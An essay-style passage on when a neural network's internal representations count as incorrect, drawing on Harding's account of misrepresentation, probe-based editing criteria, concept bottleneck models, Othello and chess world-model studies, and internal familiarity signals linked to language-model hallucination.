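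The even reading is harder to classify. Harding describes a misrepresenting vector as one that the downstream system interprets as giving a label distribution different from the true one. Taken literally, this description makes the even reading incorrect, but it also makes the 99% "noun" reading slightly incorrect, and hardly any vector in a real network would count as correct. "Misrepresentation" is more useful as a term for a state that leads later layers to treat the word as something it isn't. An even reading doesn't lead them to treat "waltzes" as a verb, although it doesn't help them treat it as a noun either.

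An undecided reading is sometimes correct. Suppose the doctor in the earlier sentence about a doctor and a patient is equally likely to be male or female. A reading that gives 50% to each then has an entropy of 1 bit and a divergence of zero. A reading that gives 99% to "male" has a much lower entropy of 0.08 bits, but a divergence of 2.33 bits.

### Why an average score cannot tell them apart

Researchers usually report an average over many inputs, which can hide the difference between uncertainty and error. Consider three imaginary encoders, each tested on 50 nouns and 50 verbs. A "confident" reading gives one label a probability of 0.99. An "even" reading gives each label a probability of 0.5, and we choose its label by coin toss when we count accuracy.

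| Encoder | Readings | Average divergence (bits) | Accuracy | Words with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 100 even | 1.00 | 50% | 0 |
| Rash | 85 confident and right, 15 confident and wrong | 1.01 | 85% | 15 |
| Patchy | 70 confident and right, 30 even | 0.31 | 85% | 0 |

The blank and rash encoders have almost the same average divergence. But the blank encoder's readings carry no information about part of speech, while the rash encoder's carry about 0.39 bits per word if its errors fall equally on nouns and verbs. Accuracy distinguishes these two encoders but is the same for the rash and patchy encoders, although only the rash encoder misrepresents any words. A researcher using both measures could separate all three encoders, but still wouldn't know which words the rash encoder got wrong. The score for the network's final output is even less direct, because later layers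 can cancel errors or add their own.

No choice of average can solve this completely, because information is measured over a whole pattern of activations, while an error occurs in one state on one input. Harding notes that a vector considered alone is a constant, so its mutual information with the label is zero. But the vector for "waltzes" in one sentence can be wrong even if the pattern as a whole is highly informative.

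Whether an individual case is an error still depends on BERT's usual pattern, because that pattern determines which vectors represent nouns and which represent verbs. If BERT normally used its current verb vectors for nouns, the same vector would correctly represent "waltzes" as a noun.

The code also depends on what the downstream system can decode. Baker and colleagues imagine brain activity in response to faces and to objects that look like faces, such as electrical outlets. A flexible decoder might separate the two groups perfectly, while even the best linear decoder would mistake some of the objects for faces. If the rest of the brain could only decode linearly, it would make these mistakes even though the activity contained the information needed to avoid them.

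The person wearing prism glasses is the extreme case, in which no information is lost but every state is wrong. Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Without the glasses, one visual state goes with "left" and another with "right", so the states carry 1 bit about the object's location. The glasses swap the two states, which still carry 1 bit. In general, no reversible relabelling $f$ changes mutual information:

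$$I(Z; f(h)) = I(Z; h)$$

Yet the wearer of the glasses now reaches the wrong way every time. A probe trained on the wearer's visual states while the glasses are on would predict the object's location perfectly, because it would learn the swapped code. A probe trained before the person put them on would be wrong every time. Researchers who retrain a probe whenever the inputs change can therefore miss errors of this kind. Similarly, the guided missile in Shea's example misrepresents its location by a constant amount and so reliably lands a kilometre north of its target.

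Baker and colleagues first attribute the wearer's mistakes to misrepresentation, but they later use the case to illustrate misuse, because the visual states contain usable information about the object's location and the problem is how that information leads to a reach. On both descriptions, a state's effect depends on the processing around it, and Yetman makes the same point about maps. But the glasses changed which visual state goes with which location, while the wearer's reaching system works as it always did, and this favours calling the state incorrect. "Misuse" would better describe someone without glasses whose visual states were normal but whose connections to the arm had become crossed. If the wearer's reaching later adapted to the glasses, the same visual state would guide the hand to the correct side and would no longer be an error.

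### Does incorrectness depend on performance after all?

On Harding's account, the vector for "waltzes" is incorrect because the processing it would normally prompt in later layers is incorrect. This seems to make the definition depend on performance again. Her formal criterion strengthens that dependence, because under it a vector misrepresents a property if and only if a correcting intervention improves the output in an expected way.

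Errors that cancel are a problem for this criterion. Suppose the network wrongly marks both the shapes and the faces as "different" and therefore answers "yes", which is correct. If a researcher corrects only one of these states, the two results no longer match and the answer changes to "no". Correcting both leaves it unchanged. Since no correction improves the output, the criterion implies that neither state misrepresents anything. The same problem arises with the model that represents a fair coin as loaded, because if the coin lands heads, correcting the model's state increases its loss from 0.014 bits to 1 bit.

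These results conflict with Harding's own statement that misrepresentation does not always degrade performance. She advises researchers to apply the criterion to inputs on which the system fails, a restriction that excludes both examples. It is then better to treat an improved output as evidence of misrepresentation than as part of what misrepresentation is.

Whether a state is incorrect still depends on performance, but through how states of that kind contribute to the task across many inputs. When the face state is "different", the network normally treats the faces as different, which normally leads to a wrong answer if they match. The state is therefore incorrect for two smiling faces, whatever the shape state is, even if the network gets the right answer on that input.

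Shea's theory makes the standard less dependent on output in another way, by also requiring that a relation between the state and the world, such as a correlation, was in place when the behaviour was stabilised. He argues that if a state's content depended only on the behaviour it led to, content would be little more than a way of sorting states by their effects. Once the content is settled, we can check whether the state is correct by looking at the faces, without knowing the network's answer.

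But the connection with performance limits when a representation can be incorrect without degrading performance. Shea discusses the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of a creature that represents a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, runs faster as a result, and gains an advantage. Shea replies that if the creature uses the state only for running away, and the faster speed is the best one for a predator at 30 feet, then the state correctly represents the predator as 30 feet away. To show that it means 20 feet, we would need another use of the state, such as aiming a stone, that separately fixes its content.

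The device that moves along a line to its charging point shows the same limit. Suppose that its register is 2 too high and that its stored value for the charging point is also 2 too high. The device still stops in the right place, because the two offsets disappear when it subtracts:

$$(T+2)-(x+2)=T-x$$

If both offsets came from recent faults, they are errors that happen to cancel. But if the device had them throughout the period in which recharging stabilised its behaviour, there is no reason to call either value wrong, because the device measures position from a different starting point. For the network that misjudges blurred images, we do have a reason to call its face state wrong on those images, even though its score is perfect. On the other 90% of inputs, the state is "same" when the faces match, and the network relies on that to answer correctly.

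## How can a suspected misrepresentation be tested?

To test whether BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, a researcher can shift the word's vector towards "noun" and see whether the model's classification of the sentence improves. The difficulty is finding the numbers that later layers use as information about part of speech, and changing that information without affecting anything else.

### Harding's conditions on an edit

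Harding points out that the test would be simple if the downstream system consisted of a probe followed by some computation on the probe's predictions, because a researcher could then overwrite the prediction. But real downstream systems handle information about many properties at once and never compute an explicit label for any of them, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the ways the downstream system might read the vector.

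A proxy must be successful, meaning its average loss on examples outside its training set is below some threshold. It must also be a plausible guess about how the later layers work. Harding provisionally suggests that a proxy should be linear, since there is evidence that networks often decode information linearly, and that no smaller probe of the same type should do at least as well. Many probes may pass, and nobody knows which one matches the downstream system, so her conditions on an edit apply to all of them.

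Let $h$ be the original vector and $a(h)$ the vector after an edit. Let $g_Z$ be any proxy for the property under test, here the part of speech of "waltzes", and $g_Y$ any proxy for some other property. An edit satisfies the ablate condition if it makes every proxy for $Z$ less certain, as measured by entropy:

$$H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h))$$

It satisfies the control condition for $Y$ if every proxy for $Y$ gives almost the same reading as before, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

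$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))) \approx 0$$

It satisfies the modify condition for a target distribution $q$ if it moves every proxy for $Z$ closer to that target:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,g_Z(a(h))) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,g_Z(h))$$

The correct condition is the modify condition with the true distribution $p$ as its target:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,g_Z(a(h))) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,g_Z(h))$$

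Since $p$ assigns "noun" a probability of 1 for "waltzes", a correcting edit must raise the probability that every proxy assigns to "noun". Both correcting and ablating edits must meet the control condition for every other property.

Harding uses ablation to test whether a system uses certain information. If it does, erasing that information should make the output worse on an input that the system gets right. To test for misrepresentation, she uses correction on inputs that the system gets wrong. Correcting the suspected misrepresentation should improve the output.

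In both tests, the output has to change "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Erasing information about whether the subject is singular should bring these probabilities closer together. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time, its output might score worse, but the change would have nothing to do with number, and Harding would take it as evidence that the edit had disturbed some other property.

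To find a correcting edit, researchers can follow the gradient of a probe's loss, changing the vector a little at a time until the probe gives the right label. Nothing in this method protects other properties, so Harding proposes adding a penalty for each of them:

$$L(h^{(k)}) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p,\, g_Z(h^{(k)})\big) + \sum_{Y \neq Z} \lambda_Y\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(g_Y(h^{(0)}),\, g_Y(h^{(k)})\big)$$

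Here $h^{(k)}$ is the vector after $k$ steps, and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as two distributions move apart. The first term falls as the reading for "waltzes" approaches "noun". The other terms rise when the edit shifts the readings of other properties away from their starting values, and the weights $\lambda_Y$ set how much each property matters. Researchers can't list every property, so Harding recommends controlling for those that appear in a plausible explanation of the output, and otherwise keeping the edit small.

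### A worked example

Suppose that the state for "waltzes" consists of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. A probe reads part of speech from the first, and the later layers use both to judge the sentence:

$$P(\text{noun}) = \sigma(2h_1) \qquad P(\text{grammatical}) = \sigma(3h_1 + h_2)$$

The logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns any number into a probability. For this sentence, the state is $(-1, 0.5)$. The second number carries information about something else, such as how common the sentence's phrasing is.

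| Edit | State | P(noun) | P(grammatical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Correct part of speech | (1, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Ablate part of speech | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Change the other number | (−1, 3) | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The original state marks "waltzes" as a verb, and the system rejects the sentence. Correcting $h_1$ raises the probability of "grammatical" from 0.08 to 0.97, as the researcher's explanation predicts.

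Ablation also improves the output here, because it erases a false signal. It satisfies the correct condition too, since an even reading is closer to the truth than one that favours "verb" (the divergence falls from 3.07 bits to 1.00). An improved output therefore doesn't by itself show that the later layers used any true information from the edit. Showing that requires the output to keep improving as the reading moves past even towards "noun", as it does in this example.

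The last row shows why the control condition is needed. Setting $h_2$ to 3 raises the output to 0.50 without changing the noun reading, so it does not correct the part of speech. A real edit can mix this change with a correction. Suppose the researcher moves $h_1$ only from −1 to −0.9 and unknowingly moves $h_2$ from 0.5 to 3. The noun reading rises to 0.14, so the edit meets the correct condition, and the output rises to 0.57. Changing $h_1$ alone would have raised the output only to 0.10.

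A probe can also read the wrong number. Suppose the state has a third number, $h_3$, that always equals $h_1$ but has no effect on the output. A probe that reads $\sigma(2h_3)$ is as successful as the original probe. If the researcher changes only $h_3$, this probe's noun reading rises to 0.88 while the output stays at 0.08, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the state did not cause the error. Harding's requirement that an edit shift every proxy guards against this mistake. In practice, she suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample. She also discusses hiding random parts of the vector while a probe is learning, which makes the probe more likely to pick up every copy of the information.

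### Uncertain states and harmless errors

Under Harding's formal definition, a state is a misrepresentation if a correcting edit improves the output, so states that are merely uncertain also qualify. Correcting the state $(0, 0.5)$, which favours neither label, would raise the output from 0.62 to 0.97. The definition even applies to $(1, 0.5)$, which marks the word as a noun, because moving $h_1$ to 2 raises the output from 0.97 to 0.998.

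To exclude these cases, the test could require that, before the edit, every proxy gives some false label more probability than the true one. When the correct answer is a probability distribution over labels, as with the doctor whose gender the sentence leaves open, the proxies must give some label clearly more probability than that distribution does.

Ablation is another check. Erasing the false signal improved the output from 0.08 to 0.62, whereas erasing a correct signal would reduce it from 0.97 to 0.62. If the reading is even, there is no signal to erase. This check assumes that the later layers treat an erased signal as neutral. They might not if, for instance, almost every word in that position is a verb and those layers treat a missing signal as they would a verb.

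The definition misses harmless errors as well as pairs of errors that cancel. Suppose we score only whether the verdict is right, and the phrasing is so common that $h_2$ is 4. The state still marks "waltzes" as a verb, but the probability of "grammatical" is 0.73, so the verdict is already right and correcting $h_1$ cannot improve it.

Yetman describes a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly. A driver who uses only the highways does just as well with this map as with an accurate one, so correcting the side streets would not improve the trip. The errors would show up on other trips, which suggests how to repair the definition. The researcher can keep the suspect part of the state fixed and vary the rest over its normal range. In the worked example, correcting $h_1$ turns a wrong verdict into a right one whenever $h_2$ is between −3 and 3. Under the repaired definition, a state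 is incorrect if correcting it would usually improve the output in situations where the system relies on the property, even if the correction makes no difference on this input. If the task never involves leaving the highways, the map counts as having no error even under this definition. Yetman would rather not tie representation to a single task.

### Correcting concepts by hand

Some networks are close to the easy case that Harding describes, in which the downstream system works on explicit predictions. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, which first predict a list of named concepts from an image, such as the colour of a bird's wings and the shape of its bill, and then predict the bird's species from that list. A person who notices that the model has predicted the wrong bill shape can correct that entry and have the model predict the species from the corrected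 list.

Later researchers have used this feature to measure how much corrections help. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), they replaced predicted concepts with the true ones a group at a time, and the accuracy of the models they proposed rose with every group. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports the harm that corrections did:

| Photographs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
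|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (many kinds of object) | 81.74% | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| CUB (birds) | 76.46% | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |

The researchers also ran a control in which they adjusted the same number of concepts for each image but scrambled which concept went with which entry. They conclude that the benefit depends on matching each concept to its own entry, not just on raising some of the numbers. The spoiled answers still need an explanation. In some, two errors may have cancelled each other out before the edit, and in others the edit may have pushed a value beyond its usual range.

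The model's error on one photograph from the same work closely fits the pattern of misrepresentation. The model answered "barbershop" because the concept "a sign that says barbershop" was strongly active, although no such sign was visible. Setting that concept to zero corrected the answer. Like the ablation in the worked example, this edit removed a false signal without adding a true one.

Average gains are harder to interpret, because a correction can help by supplying missing information. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption. The researchers added one concept to the caption of each test image from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, which raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. But a caption that leaves something out is not false. The researchers also chose the concept that ranked highest for the image's true class, so it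 may have hinted at the answer even when the image did not show that concept.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) follows a procedure closer to Harding's. The researchers took only misclassified images and corrected one concept at a time until the answer was right. They needed fewer corrections when they chose each concept by how much correcting it was likely to help than when they chose by its general importance. If one correction is enough, it points to a particular state, but a long series is less informative because some corrections may have been unnecessary or helped only in combination.

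A correction can fail because the edit does not give the model the information the researcher intended. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests several concept models on an artificial task about robots. One of them, ProbCBM, gained little from corrections to concepts that it could not recognise in the images. To correct a concept in this model, a person replaces its entry with a vector for "present" or "absent", which the model learns in training to fit its own concept detector. If the detector cannot recognise the concept, the replacement may carry little information about it. Most of the models improved when researchers corrected concepts from a well-chosen list, but corrections from automatically generated lists could make them less accurate. The researchers corrected concepts that a model was uncertain about, so even the gains are not clear evidence that its concepts had been false.

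Correcting a concept also does little if the output gets its information by another route. Researchers can check for this by deliberately making the concept false. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), the models that gained more from true concepts also lost more from false ones, as one would expect if less information bypassed their bottlenecks. If neither correcting nor falsifying a concept has much effect, the output probably doesn't depend much on that concept, and an error in it cannot explain the wrong answer.

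Some engineers deliberately give up the control condition. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a person corrects one concept and the model then updates its predictions for related concepts. This saves effort, and accuracy on a set of bird photographs with an incomplete concept list rose above 90% once people had corrected every listed concept. But if the answer improves after one correction, the cause may be one of the other concepts that changed with it. The updates can also introduce errors. On photographs of animals, the first few corrections made the model's concept predictions slightly worse overall, before further corrections improved them.

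### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Engineers build concept bottleneck models with entries for named concepts. To find out whether an ordinary network has states that work similarly, researchers have studied models that learn board games. One of these games is Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

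In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

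Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by changing its activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the model's leading predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. For another 1,000, they chose altered boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

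In Harding's terms, these edits approximate the modify intervention with a false target. Li and colleagues changed the model's correct representation of the board to an incorrect one, and the model's predictions then fit the incorrect board. This is good evidence that later layers use the representation, and it shows how a misrepresentation would affect the model's moves. It does not show that any of the model's own mistakes arise this way.

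The choice of labels also affected what probes could find. Linear probes for black and white discs were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Their linear probes read up to 99.6% of squares correctly. They then edited the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A researcher who had tried only the first set of labels could have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

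The correcting test needs positions in which the model fails. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, so late positions are a natural place to look for misread boards. Cao and colleagues trained probes to tell legal moves from illegal ones but did not test what causes the illegal moves.

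Late in the game, however, an error in the model's board may be harmless, and correcting it might not improve the prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first at which the model's leading predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer, and in some positions the probes did not find a completely correct board at any layer. They suggest that the model can use simpler rules when few squares are empty. But edits to the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model probably uses both the board and these rules.

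### Do misread boards cause illegal moves?

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested this link in chess. They trained 24 models on lists of moves, and those with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games. They then wrote programs that chose legal moves to make the models fail. For most of the models, at least one program forced an illegal move in nearly every game.

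One program chose the moves that made a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If a model acts on a misread board, its illegal moves should often be legal on the board that the probe reads. For example, a model that misrepresents a bishop as a rook might move it along a row. For models that had trained on 500,000 games, between 26% and 58% of the illegal moves fitted this pattern. For models with the largest training sets, only 2% to 19% did. (One sentence in the paper describes these figures the other way round, but its conclusion fits this reading.)

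The program that attacked the probe was sometimes no better at causing illegal moves than an opponent that played the model's preferred legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which direction of change in the final activation vector would most improve the probe's reading and which would most improve the model's prediction. The two directions were almost at right angles. They conclude that the extracted boards had no causal role in the predictions of most of their models.

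That conclusion may be too strong, because the probes read only the last layer. By then, a model may have finished using the board to choose a move. An error in a middle layer could therefore cause an illegal move even if the last layer's board was accurate or no longer affected the move. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports successful edits to the internal board of another chess model, which was trained on real games.

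The higher figures are not strong evidence for misrepresentation either. A misread board will often make some illegal moves legal, so some of the model's illegal moves would fit it by chance, and we don't know how many. A better test would start with illegal moves that are legal on the misread board. Researchers would correct only the misread squares at a middle layer and see whether the model then made a legal move. They would also need to edit other squares by a similar amount, to check that any improvement depended on correcting the error.

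### How probes and edits can mislead

A probe may find information that the network does not use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) studied a single-layer version of Othello-GPT that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from this model about as well as from the first layer of larger versions, but edits to this information showed that the model did not use it to choose its moves. An incorrect probe reading of a square therefore could not explain an illegal move.

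A failed edit does not show that the network doesn't use the information. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained networks of the same design on Othello and on three simpler versions of the game. Probes could read the board in all of them, but edits that used the probes worked less well with each simplification, even in a version where the next move still depended on the whole board.

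Brodjian and colleagues also trained a network to predict what an observer would see as two discs moved around a small artificial world. Edits based on probes for the discs' exact positions failed. They then trained a separate system to produce an internal state for any given positions, and replaced the network's state with the result. The network then predicted the right view. It could respond to information about positions, but the probe-based edits had not supplied that information in a form the network could use. A failed correction therefore does not rule out the suspected state as the source of an error.

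Editing methods can differ greatly in how often they succeed on the same model. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) compared two ways of editing a chess model's representation of the board. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, as measured by the probability of legal moves. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which break activation vectors into a large set of simpler components, succeeded only 41% of the time.

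Later layers can also undo an edit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc at one layer of Othello-GPT, and the next layer restored the original colour. Later layers can still draw on information that the edit did not touch, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer that followed. Harding instead suggests looking at the next layer's provisional prediction as well as the final output, which could reveal an effect that later layers would otherwise hide. Later layers might also undo a misrepresentation that arises without any edit.

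An edit may change the output because it makes the vector unlike any that the network normally produces. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits to a chess model had to become exponentially smaller as the game got longer for the model's outputs to stay valid. However, a vector that represents something unusual is not necessarily an unusual vector. Edits to Othello-GPT worked well even for boards that could never occur in a legal game.

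Activation patching avoids artificial states. The researcher could take the vector of a similar noun that BERT handles correctly and transplant it into the waltz sentence. But Harding points out that this assumes the transplanted vector represents its own word correctly, which is the kind of claim the test is supposed to check. Patching also shows what BERT would do with a vector from a different sentence, which may differ from the original in more than part of speech.

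A suspected misrepresentation is harder to test when other properties are read from the same numbers. In the worked example, suppose a probe for another property reads $\sigma(2(h_1 + h_2))$. Its original reading is 0.27, but correcting $h_1$ raises it to 0.95, so the edit fails the control condition. To keep this reading fixed while raising $h_1$ to 1, the researcher must lower $h_2$ from 0.5 to −1.5. The probability of "grammatical" then rises only to 0.82, compared with 0.97 when only $h_1$ was changed. This result still supports the part-of-speech explanation, but part of the original improvement came with a change in the other property.

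If two properties are correlated in the data, researchers can look for inputs where the two differ and run the test on those. For "waltzes", they might compare nouns that look like verbs with nouns that do not. If the properties cannot be separated, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

Researchers also have to decide which properties to test, and the usual tools favour some over others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. A researcher who looked for the largest patterns in the activations would find the easy feature and could miss the hard one. Interventions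 do not solve this, because researchers normally intervene on features they have already found. A strong edit to one feature can also mask the contributions of others, making the edited feature look like the only cause.

Lampinen and colleagues cite the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step can be systematic even though no simple probe could read the intermediate states. Such computation is too slow for many uses, and they suggest that such practical limits may push networks towards simpler codes.

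Researchers also can't assume that networks with the same behaviour have the same internal code. Consider a network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, that only multiplies and adds. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1 x)$$

The network on the right always gives the same output as the one on the left, but its internal state is $AW_1x$ instead of $W_1x$. In the worked example, reversing the sign of $h_1$ and changing its output weight from 3 to −3 would leave every verdict the same, but the original probe would label nouns as verbs and verbs as nouns. Researchers therefore need to train a new probe for each network, even if two networks behave identically.

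Braun, Grant and Saxe, in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025), analysed two-layer linear networks and ran simulations of nonlinear ones. They found that two networks can have similar internal states but compute different functions, or compute similar functions with different internal states. Such mismatches could still occur when the networks performed well on new inputs or were robust to input noise. Robustness to noise in the weights limited these mismatches, because networks that keep working when their weights change slightly have to use representations suited to the task.

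## How do faults in a network's encoding produce incorrect representations?

Harding describes two ways in which a network can end up with an incorrect representation. Its upstream system may process an ordinary input incorrectly, or it may work as it always has while the inputs change. If BERT marked "waltzes" as a verb in a sentence much like those in its training data, that would be a fault in the encoding. Such a fault can occur without anything breaking, because training reduces an encoder's average error, and an encoder that handles most plural nouns correctly can still encode the few that look like verbs incorrectly.

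Much of the evidence about encoding faults comes from language models that invent facts. Many of these errors have other causes, so researchers need to establish the cause of each one before counting it as a misrepresentation.

### Familiar names

Developers train chat models to admit when they don't know something. To do this selectively, a model needs internal states that differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such states in Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

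They then took the activation vector at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to split it into simpler components, called latents. Each latent $j$ received a score for how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the fraction of names for which the latent is active. A second score, with the sign reversed, identified latents for unknown names. The best latents distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. One was active for "LeBron James", and another for the non-existent player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

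Adding the "unknown" latent's direction to the vector made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" latent reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it otherwise declined. These additions were about twice the size of the vector, so they show how the model responds to a very strong signal, and it might not rely on the same signal in normal use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) draws this distinction for these two latents. Refusals also fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, which is better evidence of normal use.

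The same latents affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads, the components that copy information from one position to another, normally take facts from the last token of a name. They attend to that token more when the name is known, and adding the "unknown" latent reduced this attention even for known names. A false "unknown" signal could therefore keep the model from retrieving facts it has stored, while a false "known" signal could trigger an attempt to retrieve facts it lacks.

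Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, has a related mechanism. Features that promote "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The model declines to say which sport an unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, but it answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. The features for familiar names and known answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

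Karpathy is a familiar name, so a state that marks him as one is correct. The further signal that the model has the answer to this question seems to be false. The first can easily be correct when the second is false, because a model that processes text from left to right computes the vector at a name before it reaches the words that follow. In "When was the player LeBron James born?", the vector at "James" would be the same if the question ended with "first injured" instead of "born". At that position, the vector can represent at most that the model has facts about James in general. Any state that represents whether the model has the requested fact must come later.

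Suppressing the known-answer features improved the model's output about Karpathy, if refusing is better than naming the wrong paper. But suppressing them for Michael Jordan also made the model hesitate over a question it had answered correctly. The edit pushes the model towards refusal whether the original signal was true or false, so a refusal about Karpathy doesn't show that the signal was false.

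Errors of this kind are easier to create than to find. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, adding features specific to Michael Jordan to the prompt about Michael Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the model's top prediction. A false signal about who someone is can therefore be enough to change the answer. The edit worked cleanly in English at twice the normal strength, but the same strength broke the model's processing of Jordan's name in Arabic. At three times the normal strength or more, words from other languages appeared in the Arabic predictions, a sign that the edit had pushed the vectors outside their usual range.

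### Accurate familiarity and unreliable answers

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four Polish language models. The test used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). Brzezinka recorded how concentrated each model's internal activity was before it began to answer. In every model, a randomly chosen famous name had at least a 95% chance of scoring higher on this measure than a randomly chosen invented one (an AUROC of at least 0.95).

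The models' answers about the famous athletes were much less reliable:

| Model size (parameters) | Athletes with five correct answers out of five, strict marking | Athletes with five correct answers out of five, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smaller models usually identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Strict marking also failed some answers that the length limit had cut short. The familiarity signal more plausibly means only that the name is familiar, and is nearly always correct. If it meant that the answer will be right, it would be false for most of the famous athletes in the smaller models.

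The models also answered questions about athletes who don't exist. Of 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, only two were refusals and one was hedged. The models' internal activity distinguished the invented athletes from the famous ones, but this almost never led to a refusal. A false familiarity signal therefore cannot be the general explanation for the made-up answers.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names. An internal signal that falsely marks a name as familiar could produce these claims, but a model could also make them while representing the name as unfamiliar. Only a test of the models' internal states could distinguish the two explanations.

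A network may also give a wrong answer without any false signal inside it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 features for ones that distinguished refusals from wrong answers. One feature promoted the first word of refusals. The features most associated with wrong answers tracked only topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. In such a model, invented answers may occur simply because nothing triggers a refusal. However, the search could have missed a signal that these features did not isolate.

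### Errors in early layers and errors in extraction

A language model appears to complete "The capital city of France is" in stages. The early and middle layers add facts about France to the vector at the last token of its name. Attention heads in later layers then select the requested fact and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) investigated which stage fails when the answer is wrong.

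The study used about 80,000 factual prompts and tested three models. It read their intermediate states with the "logit lens", which applies a model's own output layer to an earlier vector to see which words that vector makes most likely. The study classed an error as a failure to extract the answer if the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at some layer while the model was processing the name. If the right answer never ranked that high, the study classed the error as a failure of "enrichment", meaning that the early layers had not added the fact.

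| Model | Correct answers | Errors due to enrichment | Errors due to extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

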